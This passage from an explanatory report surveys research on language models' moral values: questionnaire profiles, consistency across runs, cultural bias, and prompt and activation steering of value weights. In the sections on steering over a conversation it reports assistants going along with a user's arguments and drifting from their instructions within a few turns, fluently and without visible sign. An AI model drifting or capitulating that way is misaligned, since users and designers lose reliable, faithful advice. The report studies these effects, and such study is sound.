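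The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as the Americans did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The largest difference was on loyalty. Kirgis suggests this is because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, as it does for the joking employee, who is telling the truth.

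For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so this trend may not have continued. Distance from the average American is also not a moral failing, and many traditions would agree. For a designer, the result suggests that choosing a more capable model will not by itself provide a more representative one.

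Questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory show a similar lean. In *STONIC* (2026), 14 models completed a 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. They scored highest on self-direction (+0.84), followed by universalism (+0.81) and benevolence (+0.70). They scored −0.64 on both tradition and conformity, and lowest on power. People in most societies also rank benevolence high and power low, so the models differ from them mainly in degree.

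In the largest comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues put about 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-value space as those of some 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other (0.484). About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from a difference in averages, not in spread. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models share a narrow set of values outside the normal human range.

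That conclusion is stronger than the country figures support. A country's average combines people with opposed priorities, so many individuals must also be far from every country's average. Zhang and colleagues also report that about half of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than any national group. But repeated answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than like answers from a nation. The clustering of models from different companies is better evidence that their values are alike.

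Which values the models appear to favor depends partly on the method. In this comparison, many of the models were closest to a human type that made up about a tenth of the respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. In the *STONIC* questionnaire, power ranked last and stimulation sixth. Of the three values, only self-direction was high in both studies.

### Models that agree with everything

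The lean can disappear on the original MFQ. *AI Psychometrics* compared several models with politically moderate Americans and found that the models put more emphasis on loyalty, authority and purity, the foundations that conservatives usually stress.

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues found something similar in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave moral statements to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek model and an open model with few safeguards, and compared the models' combined answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from an earlier study. Without any political instructions, the models agreed with the statements for every moral foundation more than either group did. On a six-point scale, their answers averaged 0.88 points higher than the liberals' and 0.70 points higher than the conservatives'.

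Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models matched neither group. But centring the results, by subtracting the average difference between the models and each group from the difference on each foundation, puts the models' profile within 0.27 points of the conservatives' on every foundation. It is 0.81 points above the liberals' on purity and 0.71 below on care. This need not mean that the models are conservative, because a habit of agreeing with nearly every statement can produce a similar profile. Such a habit gives high scores on all five foundations, and conservatives' scores are also fairly even across them.

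The same correction changes the results on role-play. The researchers told the models to answer as a conservative. In another condition, they also gave the models a conservative's life story, such as that of a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in a small Iowa town. The table shows how far the models' answers exceeded those of real conservatives, before and after centring.

| Foundation | Told to answer as a conservative | After centring | Given a life story as well | After centring |
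|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.80 | +0.17 | +0.56 | −0.39 |
| Fairness | +0.63 | 0.00 | +0.29 | −0.66 |
| Loyalty | +0.80 | +0.17 | +1.13 | +0.19 |
| Authority | +0.44 | −0.19 | +1.38 | +0.44 |
| Purity | +0.49 | −0.14 | +1.38 | +0.43 |

(The paper prints the first purity figure with a minus sign, but its other figures imply a plus.)

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues say that the models failed entirely to imitate conservatives but did better with liberals. After centring, the simple instruction worked about equally well for both, and most of the apparent failure was excess agreement. The researchers asked for answers from 0 to 5 but describe scoring from 1 to 6, and centring also removes the resulting doubt about the scale.

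The life stories did produce a caricature, in which the models gave authority and purity too much importance relative to care and fairness. An AI advisor that knows a user's age, town and church could misjudge her values in the same way. A designer who wants a conservative perspective may do better to ask the model for one directly than to invent a person who holds it.

### Differences between models, and between runs

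In Kirgis's results, models from the same company tended to resemble one another. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average, and only Meta's and xAI's rated breaches of mere social convention at least as harshly as people did.

In a study for the January 2026 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, Oliver and colleagues tested how steady such differences are. They gave six models 90 vignettes of the same kind five times, in a different order each time. The second column of the table shows how much more harshly each model judged violations of care and fairness than violations of the three binding foundations, on the scale from 0 to 4. The other columns show how reliably one run, and the average of five runs, distinguished the worse acts from the milder ones, with 1 as the maximum.

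| Model | Care and fairness minus binding | Reliability of one run | Reliability of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V-3 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Mistral | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Grok 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

All six models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly, but that alone does not show that they favor those values. The loyalty vignettes may describe milder acts, and the study had no human group for comparison. Comparing the models with each other is more informative because they all rated the same acts. Claude's gap in harshness was nearly twice Grok's.

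The last column follows from the one before it by a standard formula, where *r* is the reliability of one run and *k* the number of runs:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For Gemini, this gives a reliability of 5 × 0.505 / (1 + 4 × 0.505) = 0.84 for the average of five runs. On loyalty alone, the reliability of one run was only 0.049, and by the same formula it would take 78 runs to reach 0.8. This may be partly because Gemini rated most of the loyalty vignettes about equally, leaving little difference between them to measure. People who ask for advice usually get the result of one run, without the averaging available to researchers.

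Small models can be much less consistent. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four models of about seven to nine billion parameters the 40-portrait PVQ ten times each. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every portrait, Llama-3-8B on 77.5 per cent of them and Qwen2.5-7B on 52.5 per cent. Mistral-7B never changed an answer. The measure is strict, because even a model that gives its usual answer 95 per cent of the time will deviate at least once in ten attempts on about 40 per cent of the questions. On dilemmas with two options, rather than the PVQ's six-point scale, GLM4-9B gave the same answer every time. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options explains much of the difference.

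A model that gives the same answer to a repeated question may still change it when the prompt changes. Mistral-7B was perfectly consistent when the text stayed the same, but after minor changes to the prompt it kept its original answers to the portraits only about 21 per cent of the time. On the two-option dilemmas, Llama-3-8B favoured whichever option came second, and it kept only 33 per cent of its choices between values when the researchers swapped the contents of the options. A designer who tested it with only one order could have mistaken this bias for a preference for security.

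Larger models' scores vary less when the instructions are reworded, but they still vary. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), five leading models each rewrote the instructions for the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The standard deviation of the resulting scores was 9.3 per cent of their average, compared with 2.5 per cent for decisions about concrete scenarios.

Models' rankings relative to each other are more stable than their individual scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible actions, to measure how secular their choices were and how much they favoured self-expression. Changing the topic, the role the model played, the language or the temperature could move a score by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. For someone choosing an advisor, a finding that one model is more traditional than another is therefore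 more reliable than a score of 0.6 on tradition. Didenko and colleagues also reviewed 14 earlier instruments, and only three came with statistics on whether their results repeat.

### Whether a model has Schwartz's circle

People who value tradition highly tend to value conformity too, and to care less about stimulation. Rozen and colleagues tested whether models' answers show the same pattern. They gave the 57-portrait PVQ to six models 300 times with each of five prompts at each of two temperatures. One prompt contained only the instructions. Three others added a name, a few demographic details or a short model-written character sketch. The fifth, which the researchers call a value anchor, told the model to answer as a person who cares about one particular thing, such as obeying all rules and laws.

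For each set of answers, the researchers calculated how strongly every pair of the 19 values correlated, then drew a map on which strongly correlated values lay close together. They rotated and shifted this map to match the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A result of 0 would mean identical maps. The table gives the results at the higher temperature, 0.7.

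| Model | Instructions only | Name | Demographic details | Character sketch | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

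With instructions alone, the maps fitted the human circle poorly. Rozen and colleagues take this as a sign that a model is not like an individual with coherent priorities. In some cases they found that a model's answers to portraits of the same value were inconsistent, which supports their interpretation. In others its answers hardly varied from run to run, which is harder to interpret because the human circle comes from differences between people. A single person who took the test 300 times and always gave the same answers would not produce the circle either.

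With a value anchor, nearly every map came close to the human one. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and values on the opposite side scored low. The prompt named only one value, so the models must have supplied the rest of the pattern from what they had learned about people, or perhaps about Schwartz's theory.

If an advisor has a passage for each value, a model that writes as someone who cares about tradition will probably sound like a believable person. But the passage may also bring in conformity and security and play down self-direction, even though the woman deciding about her father wanted to know only about tradition.

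### American answers from Chinese models

Most of the models in these studies come from American companies, which might explain the lean. Haslett and colleagues tested this by giving ten American and ten Chinese models the MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about how justifiable various actions are, from divorce to the death penalty. They compared each model's pattern of answers with those of individual people. The MFQ-2 comparison used 517 Chinese and 515 Americans, and the survey comparison used 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans. Their measure of similarity is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

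All 20 models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the MFQ-2, their similarity to Americans was about 0.18 higher, and a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to this gap. On the survey, the gap was about 0.30, and only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it came from China, made its answers slightly more like those of Chinese people. On the MFQ-2, matching the language to the people in the comparison raised similarity by less than 0.02, as did matching the persona.

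Care contributes more to the MFQ-2 gap than any other foundation. Leaving out its six items narrows the gap by about a third, but leaving out any other foundation does not detectably narrow it. The models and the Americans rated Care above every other foundation, while the Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. Haslett and colleagues connect this with training that teaches models to avoid harm. On the survey, the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

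On the MFQ-2, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Part of the gap found for the models may therefore come from how much the Chinese respondents differed from one another. This cannot explain all of it, because the gap was considerably larger for each of the 20 models than for the average Chinese answers.

The language of a questionnaire seems to affect models' answers less than it used to. Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 in eight languages to four models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Haslett and colleagues report that these models rated care, loyalty and purity higher in languages such as English and French than in Chinese or Japanese. *Knowing But Not Doing* tested newer American and Chinese models on the PVQ and found that each model's profiles in different languages correlated at 0.95 or more. Such a model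 would answer a Chinese user in good Chinese, but with much the same value profile it shows in other languages.

### Estimates of other people's values

People may also ask an advisor what others value. The woman's brother, for instance, might marry into a Moroccan family and want to know what his wife's parents expect of him. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* tests whether models can answer such questions. Aliah Zewail and three colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2, ten times per question. They compared the 103,680 replies with the answers of 90,802 people, adjusted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

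The models overestimated the moral concern of people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers also ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. The pattern persisted when they used local languages in nine countries, with 4,666 new participants. It also appeared in a separate dataset from 63 countries on the seven kinds of cooperation in Curry's theory.

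Some of the error may reflect how people answer questionnaires more than what they value. As with Egypt and Japan, one country's scores may be higher than another's partly because its people more readily choose high numbers. A model that predicted Moroccans' priorities correctly but missed this habit would seem to underestimate their moral concern. The habit would not explain why the models put some foundations too high and others too low in the same country. The errors on care are better evidence than those on purity, because purity is the foundation that researchers can least safely compare across countries.

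Newer models may be better at estimating a country's moral attitudes. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the judgements of many older or smaller models had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with moral attitudes across countries. Advanced models trained to follow instructions did substantially better, though they still fitted Western countries best. The brother would learn little about two particular Moroccans from even a perfect estimate for Morocco, and he could ask them instead.

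### What a designer can do with a model's profile

A designer who asks one model to write a passage for every value should not assume the model is neutral among them. Given Kirgis's evidence, the passage on loyalty is the first one to check. If the model tends to judge disloyalty leniently, it may treat the brother's three years of driving as a question of fairness and say little about what family members owe one another. If the values are Schwartz's, the passages on tradition and conformity need the same check. A low score is a reason to check a passage, but the questionnaires don't measure whether the passage will be weak.

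The designer should test the exact model and instructions that the advisor will use, since a new persona or version can change the profile. Because wording affects the answers, testing several wordings with the options in different orders will reveal more than running the same prompt a hundred times. The designer should also centre the scores around the model's average rating, or a model that agrees with everything will seem to hold every value strongly. The scores then need to be compared with people's answers to the same items. Choosing which people to compare with is a moral decision, since a model that matches the average American on loyalty may still seem cold to a Moroccan family.

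The designer could also switch to another company's model, since the differences between companies are fairly stable, but on present evidence a Chinese model would not give care much less weight than an American one. Other options are to have different models write different passages, or to ask people who score high on loyalty, such as the woman's brother, to read the loyalty passage before any user does.

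## Whether value scores carry over to advice and can be adjusted

A reader who scores high on loyalty can tell a designer that the loyalty passage is weak, but the designer must then get the model to write a better one. An advisor that works from a user's value weights depends even more on the model, which has to recognize which value a consideration belongs to, give advice that fits the user's profile, and change the advice when the user changes a weight. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but usually one at a time and on models smaller or older than those people use now.

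### Recognizing the value at stake

Suppose the woman tells the advisor that in her family, children have always looked after their parents. On Schwartz's list this is tradition. If the model classifies it as conformity instead, it will answer a point about obedience that she did not make. The mistake could also change the recommendation, because none of the four weights she chose earlier was for conformity, so her remark would add nothing to the sum.

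Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, measured how often models make such mistakes. They had two language models sort more than 40,000 short Russian texts into Schwartz's ten values, and kept 1,000 texts on which the two agreed, 100 for each value. They then asked 21 other models to name the value each text expressed most clearly, along with a second and third choice. These models were given the names of the values but not their definitions. One model gave too many unusable answers. The other 20 put the right value first for 68.3 per cent of the texts and among their three choices for 89.2 per cent.

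Two people also labelled every text, using a guide to the definitions. Their labels matched the official ones 78.1 per cent of the time, but they agreed with each other on only 62.4 per cent of the texts. Some texts evidently express two values about equally well, and a model that picks the other one has made only a minor mistake. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, scored higher than the people, at 85.9 per cent, but models had also selected the texts and supplied the official labels, which probably helped it.

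The errors followed a pattern. The table shows how often the models confused four pairs of neighbouring values.

| Value in the text | Value the models named instead | How often (%) | How often they made the opposite mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5 | 2.9 |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7 | 2.3 |

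Stimulation and hedonism are hard to tell apart, but the other mistakes go almost entirely in one direction. Chetvergov and colleagues read 62 texts that at least half the models had got wrong in the same way. The models tended to label a demand on behalf of everyone as kindness towards someone in particular, and a rule as the safety it brings. They also labelled inherited practices as obedience, and would do the same with the woman's remark about her family.

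Overall, the models recognized tradition in only 60.5 per cent of the texts that expressed it, compared with 81.8 per cent for benevolence. Across the whole set, their errors overstated the texts' concern with openness to change by about five percentage points and understated their concern with conservation by about three. An advisor that built a user's profile from her messages would make the same errors.

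Systems differ in which values they misidentify. The program that Yao and colleagues trained performed worst on benevolence. In the Russian test, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, while most of Gemma-4-26B's errors of this kind were small. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than unrelated models.

When a model confused neighbouring values, the right one was its second or third choice 87.5 per cent of the time, so the advisor could show the woman its best two or three guesses and let her choose.

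### Answers that appeal to people who hold a value

Labels of this kind record the value a reader sees in a text, but people who hold that value might not see their own views in the text. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead based its labels on the raters' own values. It collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice columnist or a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. About 46 people rated each answer on how similar it was to their own thoughts, and all 681 participants also filled in the 21-portrait PVQ. An answer counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' benevolence scores.

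Much existing labelling fails by this standard. In a sample from the *Value FULCRA* data, only 10 per cent of the texts matched their labels. Han and colleagues also first asked GPT-4o to write each answer for a particular value, and only 11.25 per cent of the answers matched that value. This seems to count against an advisor with a passage for each value.

However, the standard requires a passage to separate people with high scores on a value from people with low ones, which an advisor may not need. A passage saying that the woman's father should not lie on the floor for hours after a fall is plainly about benevolence, but it would not separate them because nearly everyone agrees with it. The standard is also loose. The 520 answers and ten values make 5,200 combinations, and with 46 raters about 4 per cent of them, or some 220, would pass by chance. The researchers found 549 that passed.

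They then asked 44 models how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. Most models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. The low scores for power and tradition match the questionnaires, but universalism, which came second in the *STONIC* results, was only about average here. Realistic exchanges therefore give a somewhat different profile from abstract portraits, though the models were still rating answers and not writing them.

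### From a stated profile to a judgement

In an early test, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two instruments from Moral Foundations Theory: the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and a set of vignettes about moral violations. Both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument, but the values they endorsed in the abstract contradicted their judgements of the concrete cases. The researchers call this hypocrisy.

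Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. In November 2023 they put four medical dilemmas to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each. Two dilemmas, on flu vaccines and on experimental therapy abroad, set universalism against power, and the chatbots chose the universalist option in 75 and 95 per cent of runs. The other two, on dialysis at the end of life and on contraception, set self-direction against tradition, and the chatbots chose the self-directed option every time.

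These choices fit the profiles of three of the chatbots. But those chatbots might also have agreed because medical ethics favours equal treatment and the patient's own choice. GPT-3.5 is a better test of whether profiles predict choices, because it rated power and tradition higher than most people do and self-direction lower. On flu vaccines it chose the power option in 90 per cent of runs, as its profile would suggest, but on the other three dilemmas it gave much the same answers as the other chatbots.

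*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values models stated with the actions they chose in various cultural and social scenarios. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.653.

Giving advice differs from choosing an action from a list. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the original MFQ and then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. GPT-4o judged whether each reply recommended the action that affirmed a given foundation. The models' rankings on the questionnaire and in their advice were at best weakly related for every foundation, and sometimes negatively related. Models that scored higher on authority, for example, were not reliably more inclined to tell people not to oppose an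 authority.

The models' test scores correlated with one another much as people's do. For example, models that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on a test of hostile sexism. But scores can be consistent across questionnaires and still be a poor guide to advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet it filled reference letters for women with praise for their warmth. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt questions on sensitive subjects trigger safety training that a practical request does not.

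Only 16 models gave usable advice. In a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so Jung and colleagues could have missed a modest link. Even so, the result casts doubt on matching users to models by their value scores, as the Value Compass platform does. A user could choose the model whose profile is closest to her own and get advice that reflects that profile no better than any other model's advice would.

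### Making models rank values

A model can rate everything highly on a questionnaire, but advice usually requires it to put one thing before another. Zheng and colleagues had 12 models rank 140 statements that 35 people had sorted. Software then divided each ranking into nine levels using the same quotas the people had followed, with eight statements in the top level, 28 in the middle and eight in the bottom. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures.

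Models that ranked consistently did not necessarily rank as people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated rankings at temperature zero had an average correlation of 0.997, but its arrangement of the statements had a similarity of only 0.065 to the human one, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-5.1 had the highest similarity, at 0.372, but its rankings correlated at less than 0.5 between runs. Rewording the request changed GPT-5.1's rankings even more. Its average rankings under the old and new wordings had a correlation of 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature, though this check used only three runs for each wording.

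Some of the low similarity may arise because the researchers compared differences between people with differences between runs of one model, as in the tests for Schwartz's circle. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so the researchers could not calculate an arrangement for them. A simpler comparison of each model's average ranking with the three human outlooks also found only weak matches, the best being 0.33.

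Ranking 140 statements at once is much harder than anything the woman would ask for, since her question involves perhaps four values. A designer could test an advisor more fairly by checking whether the model ranks those four in the same order under several wordings.

### Steering by prompt

A model's own priorities would matter less if the advisor could impose the user's priorities on it. The simplest way is to write them into the prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues tried this in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) and found that it changed how much models gave in a separate charity-donation task, though in an unexpected direction. Models told to prioritize care gave 39 per cent less than models told to prioritize loyalty.

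Andersen and Dichas tested prompts on six small open models with the Norwegian MFQ. Three failed an attention check, and their average scores looked quite human only because their answers were flat or stayed near the middle of the scale whatever the question. The researchers gave the other three a short prompt telling them to answer as an adult Norwegian who grew up in a welfare state and holds moderate moral views. This brought their scores 44, 62 and 77 per cent closer to the Norwegian average.

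The percentages refer to a squared distance that accounts for how much Norwegians differ on each foundation and how the foundations vary together. With five foundations, individual Norwegians are about 5 from their own average on this measure. Gemma 4 was at 3.65 before steering, already closer to the average than a typical Norwegian, and at 2.05 after steering.

Descriptions of a moral outlook had clearer effects. One described a character who cared above all about protecting vulnerable individuals, and another a character who cared most about loyalty, institutions and tradition. Switching between them moved scores on the individualizing and binding foundations by 20 to 33 points in total, out of a possible 60. The descriptions mention much the same things as the questionnaire, so this shows that the models can follow an instruction, but not that their advice would change.

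Personal details can distort a model's answers, as the conservative life stories did. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a man, it scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than when they told it to answer as a woman. But in the European Social Survey, women score 0.11 points higher on tradition than men.

### Steering by activation

The other method changes the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes a text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a simple calculation can recover moral foundations from these numbers, particularly in the middle layers. Researchers can look for a direction that separates two values, and then push the numbers along it while the model writes:

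steering direction = average activation for texts expressing value A − average activation for texts expressing value B

new activation = old activation + strength × steering direction

Suppose the lists had only two numbers instead of thousands. If self-direction texts average (3, 1) and security texts average (1, 2), the steering direction is (2, −1). With a strength of 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5), which is closer to the self-direction texts. With a strength of −0.5, it becomes (1, 2.5), which is closer to the security texts. In principle, a designer could raise or lower a user's weight on a value by changing the strength.

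Andersen and Dichas did not get this to work. They took their direction from a single pair of sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal. In Gemma 4, the push towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. The opposite push, which should have lowered loyalty, raised it by 1.0. In the two Qwen models, the scores for all five foundations became almost identical. Two sentences differ in many ways besides the value, so a direction averaged over many texts might do better.

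### Steering over a conversation

The woman would probably not stop after one answer. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of steering over ten-turn conversations, with a steering direction averaged over many labelled texts. They wrote five scenarios in which self-direction conflicts with security and five in which universalism conflicts with power. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Another language model played the user and, in most conditions, argued for one of the two values.

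The researchers steered the assistant in four ways. They gave it an instruction at the start, either alone or with reminders whenever a judge model detected drift. They also shifted its activations toward a target, either at a fixed strength or at a strength that fell as the activations aligned more closely with the target. After each turn, a probe (a simple formula fitted to labelled texts) estimated from the assistant's activations how strongly the conversation expressed each value.

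Without steering, the assistants leaned towards universalism over power and self-direction over security. When only the user argued for a value, the assistant tended to go along with the user. When the user argued for one value and the researchers steered the assistant towards the other, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether that side was the user or the steering.

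These results are averages over ten turns, and the scores changed a good deal within that span. In one condition, the assistant was instructed to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. Qwen3-14B began at 2.10 on the probe's scale, where 0 means the two values balance, and dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. The larger Llama model declined from 1.13 to 0.40 over the conversation, while the smaller one stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

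The effect of instructions could fade even when the user supported them. When both the prompt and the user supported power, the smaller Llama model moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it favoured universalism again. If the woman asked the advisor to put her father's safety first, a model with these biases might do so in its first reply but favour her own freedom again a few messages later. Its replies would still be fluent, so she would have no obvious sign of the change.

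Activation steering kept to the intended direction better but often made the text less coherent. When the researchers steered Qwen3-14B towards security at a fixed strength and the user also argued for security, its coherence score fell from 83.5 to 25.0 out of 100 because its replies got stuck in repetitive loops. With adjustable strength, the score was still only 46.3. Steering the same model towards self-direction did not cause this problem, so a designer who tested only that direction would have missed it.

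The probe is the weakest part of the evidence. Liscio and colleagues fitted it to three labelled datasets and did not check it against human judgements of the conversations. The labels in two of these datasets, ValueNet and the *Value FULCRA* data, failed Han and colleagues' test. A reader might therefore not notice some of the measured drift. A language model also played the user, and a real person might argue more persuasively or lose interest.

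### When one value moves another

Strengthening one value may change others that the user wanted to leave alone. Schwartz's circle predicts some of these changes for neighbouring values. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) used 29,568 generated test items, each pairing a social scenario with an action that supports or violates a value. Four models rated the actions before and after being steered with examples in the prompt. The table shows how far each target value moved with eight examples, on a scale where value scores run from −1 to +1. Chen and Shen count a negative figure as a failure.

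| Target | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More security | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Less power | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Less hedonism | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Less stimulation | 0.51 | −0.14 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Hedonism and stimulation moved a good deal in three of the four models. Security, which the woman is more likely to want to adjust, moved little in any of them. Training Qwen3-4B to give power less weight helped only slightly. The best gain was 0.125 when the training data consisted of pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.029 when it consisted of example answers. (Chen and Shen's text credits the example answers with the higher gains, which their table contradicts.)

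Chen and Shen measured the side effects, which they call a tax, by checking whether a change in one value correlated with changes in others across the scenarios. They combined these correlations into one score for each model and target. Conformity, tradition and security were often the values most strongly correlated with the rest. Chen and Shen also argue that similar gains can come with very different side effects.

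The published scores make the tax look small. With prompts, they all lie between 0.09 and 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.01 or 0.02, so few of the differences are clear. The formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the calculation must leave out these self-correlations. A score of 0.12 then implies a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between the changes in two values.

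Han and colleagues found a much larger side effect by comparing average scores. When they told GPT-4o to prioritize universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, the target value rose more than any other. But when they told it to prioritize benevolence, benevolence rose by 0.11 and security by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Most models already rank benevolence near the top, so it may have had little room to rise, but that would not explain the jump in security. An advisor with this fault would respond to the woman's concern for her father by recommending alarms and handrails, when she might have meant that he needed company.

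Some values are also harder to adjust than others. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts, step-by-step reasoning and further training on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They judged a prompt to be enough for 13 of the 20 combinations of model and value. Power needed training in both models. Tradition needed training in Llama, and the researchers classed it as beyond the reach of ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen. Many models also easily miss Tradition in what a user writes.

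### Keeping the weights outside the model

A designer can avoid several of these failures by having ordinary software, rather than the model, store the woman's weights and calculate the totals. The model then only identifies the values at stake and rates her options on each. Changing a weight changes the totals exactly as the formula requires, however long the conversation runs. Current evidence suggests that models can identify the values fairly well if the user checks the labels, but none of these experiments tested how well models rate the options.

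If an advisor presents a passage for each value, generating each one with a separate request seems best. Dynamic Moral Profiling, which gives the model a new profile with every request, brought the model's verdicts much closer to people's. Separate requests also give the model no time to drift from the instruction. Drift becomes a problem again when the woman starts arguing with the passage on tradition, because the model then has to defend a value that she may not favour and that its training may not favour either. The software could repeat the instruction at every turn, though the reminders in Liscio and colleagues' experiment did not reliably prevent drift.

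Stronger models may hold a position better. The steering experiments didn't test the strongest models now available, only models with at most 70 billion parameters and older commercial ones such as GPT-4o. In the ten-turn conversations, the largest model responded more to its own instructions than the two smaller ones did. But newer models also gave way to pushback in FaithfulBench, where a page of guidance helped more than a single line. So an advisor that has to defend tradition in a long conversation will probably need the arguments for tradition as well as the weight assigned to it.

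## What people choose when advisors are matched to their values

Even if a model could follow the woman's weights perfectly through a long conversation, she might not want an advisor that shares her values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want one. They separated two things an advisor can share with a user: the decision it recommends and the values it appeals to.

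### One value, two decisions

In one dilemma, the user's best friend Maya has spent months planning her thirtieth birthday party and is anxious about it, but the user is burned out and has an important presentation on Monday. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.5 argue for each option from benevolence and again from achievement, even though these values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle and it seems obvious which option each supports.

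| Recommendation | Reasons from benevolence | Reasons from achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Maya has always supported the user and should not face the day alone | Keeping a commitment under pressure shows discipline and builds a reputation for reliability |
| Stay home and prepare | An exhausted guest cannot be warm or attentive, so the friendship gains more from a proper meeting later | The presentation tests the user's competence and calls for rest and focus |

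The 121 participants, who lived in the United States or Britain, first completed the 21-portrait PVQ. Their scores determined what three chatbots told them about each of eight dilemmas. For a participant who ranked benevolence above achievement, the fully matched advisor recommended going to the party for Maya's sake. The decision-only advisor also recommended going, but for the sake of the participant's reputation. The reasons-only advisor recommended staying at home for the sake of the friendship. After reading all three replies, participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

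People chose the reasons-only advisor 40 per cent of the time, the fully matched one 31 per cent and the decision-only one 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to the obvious choice if the argument for it starts from something they care about.

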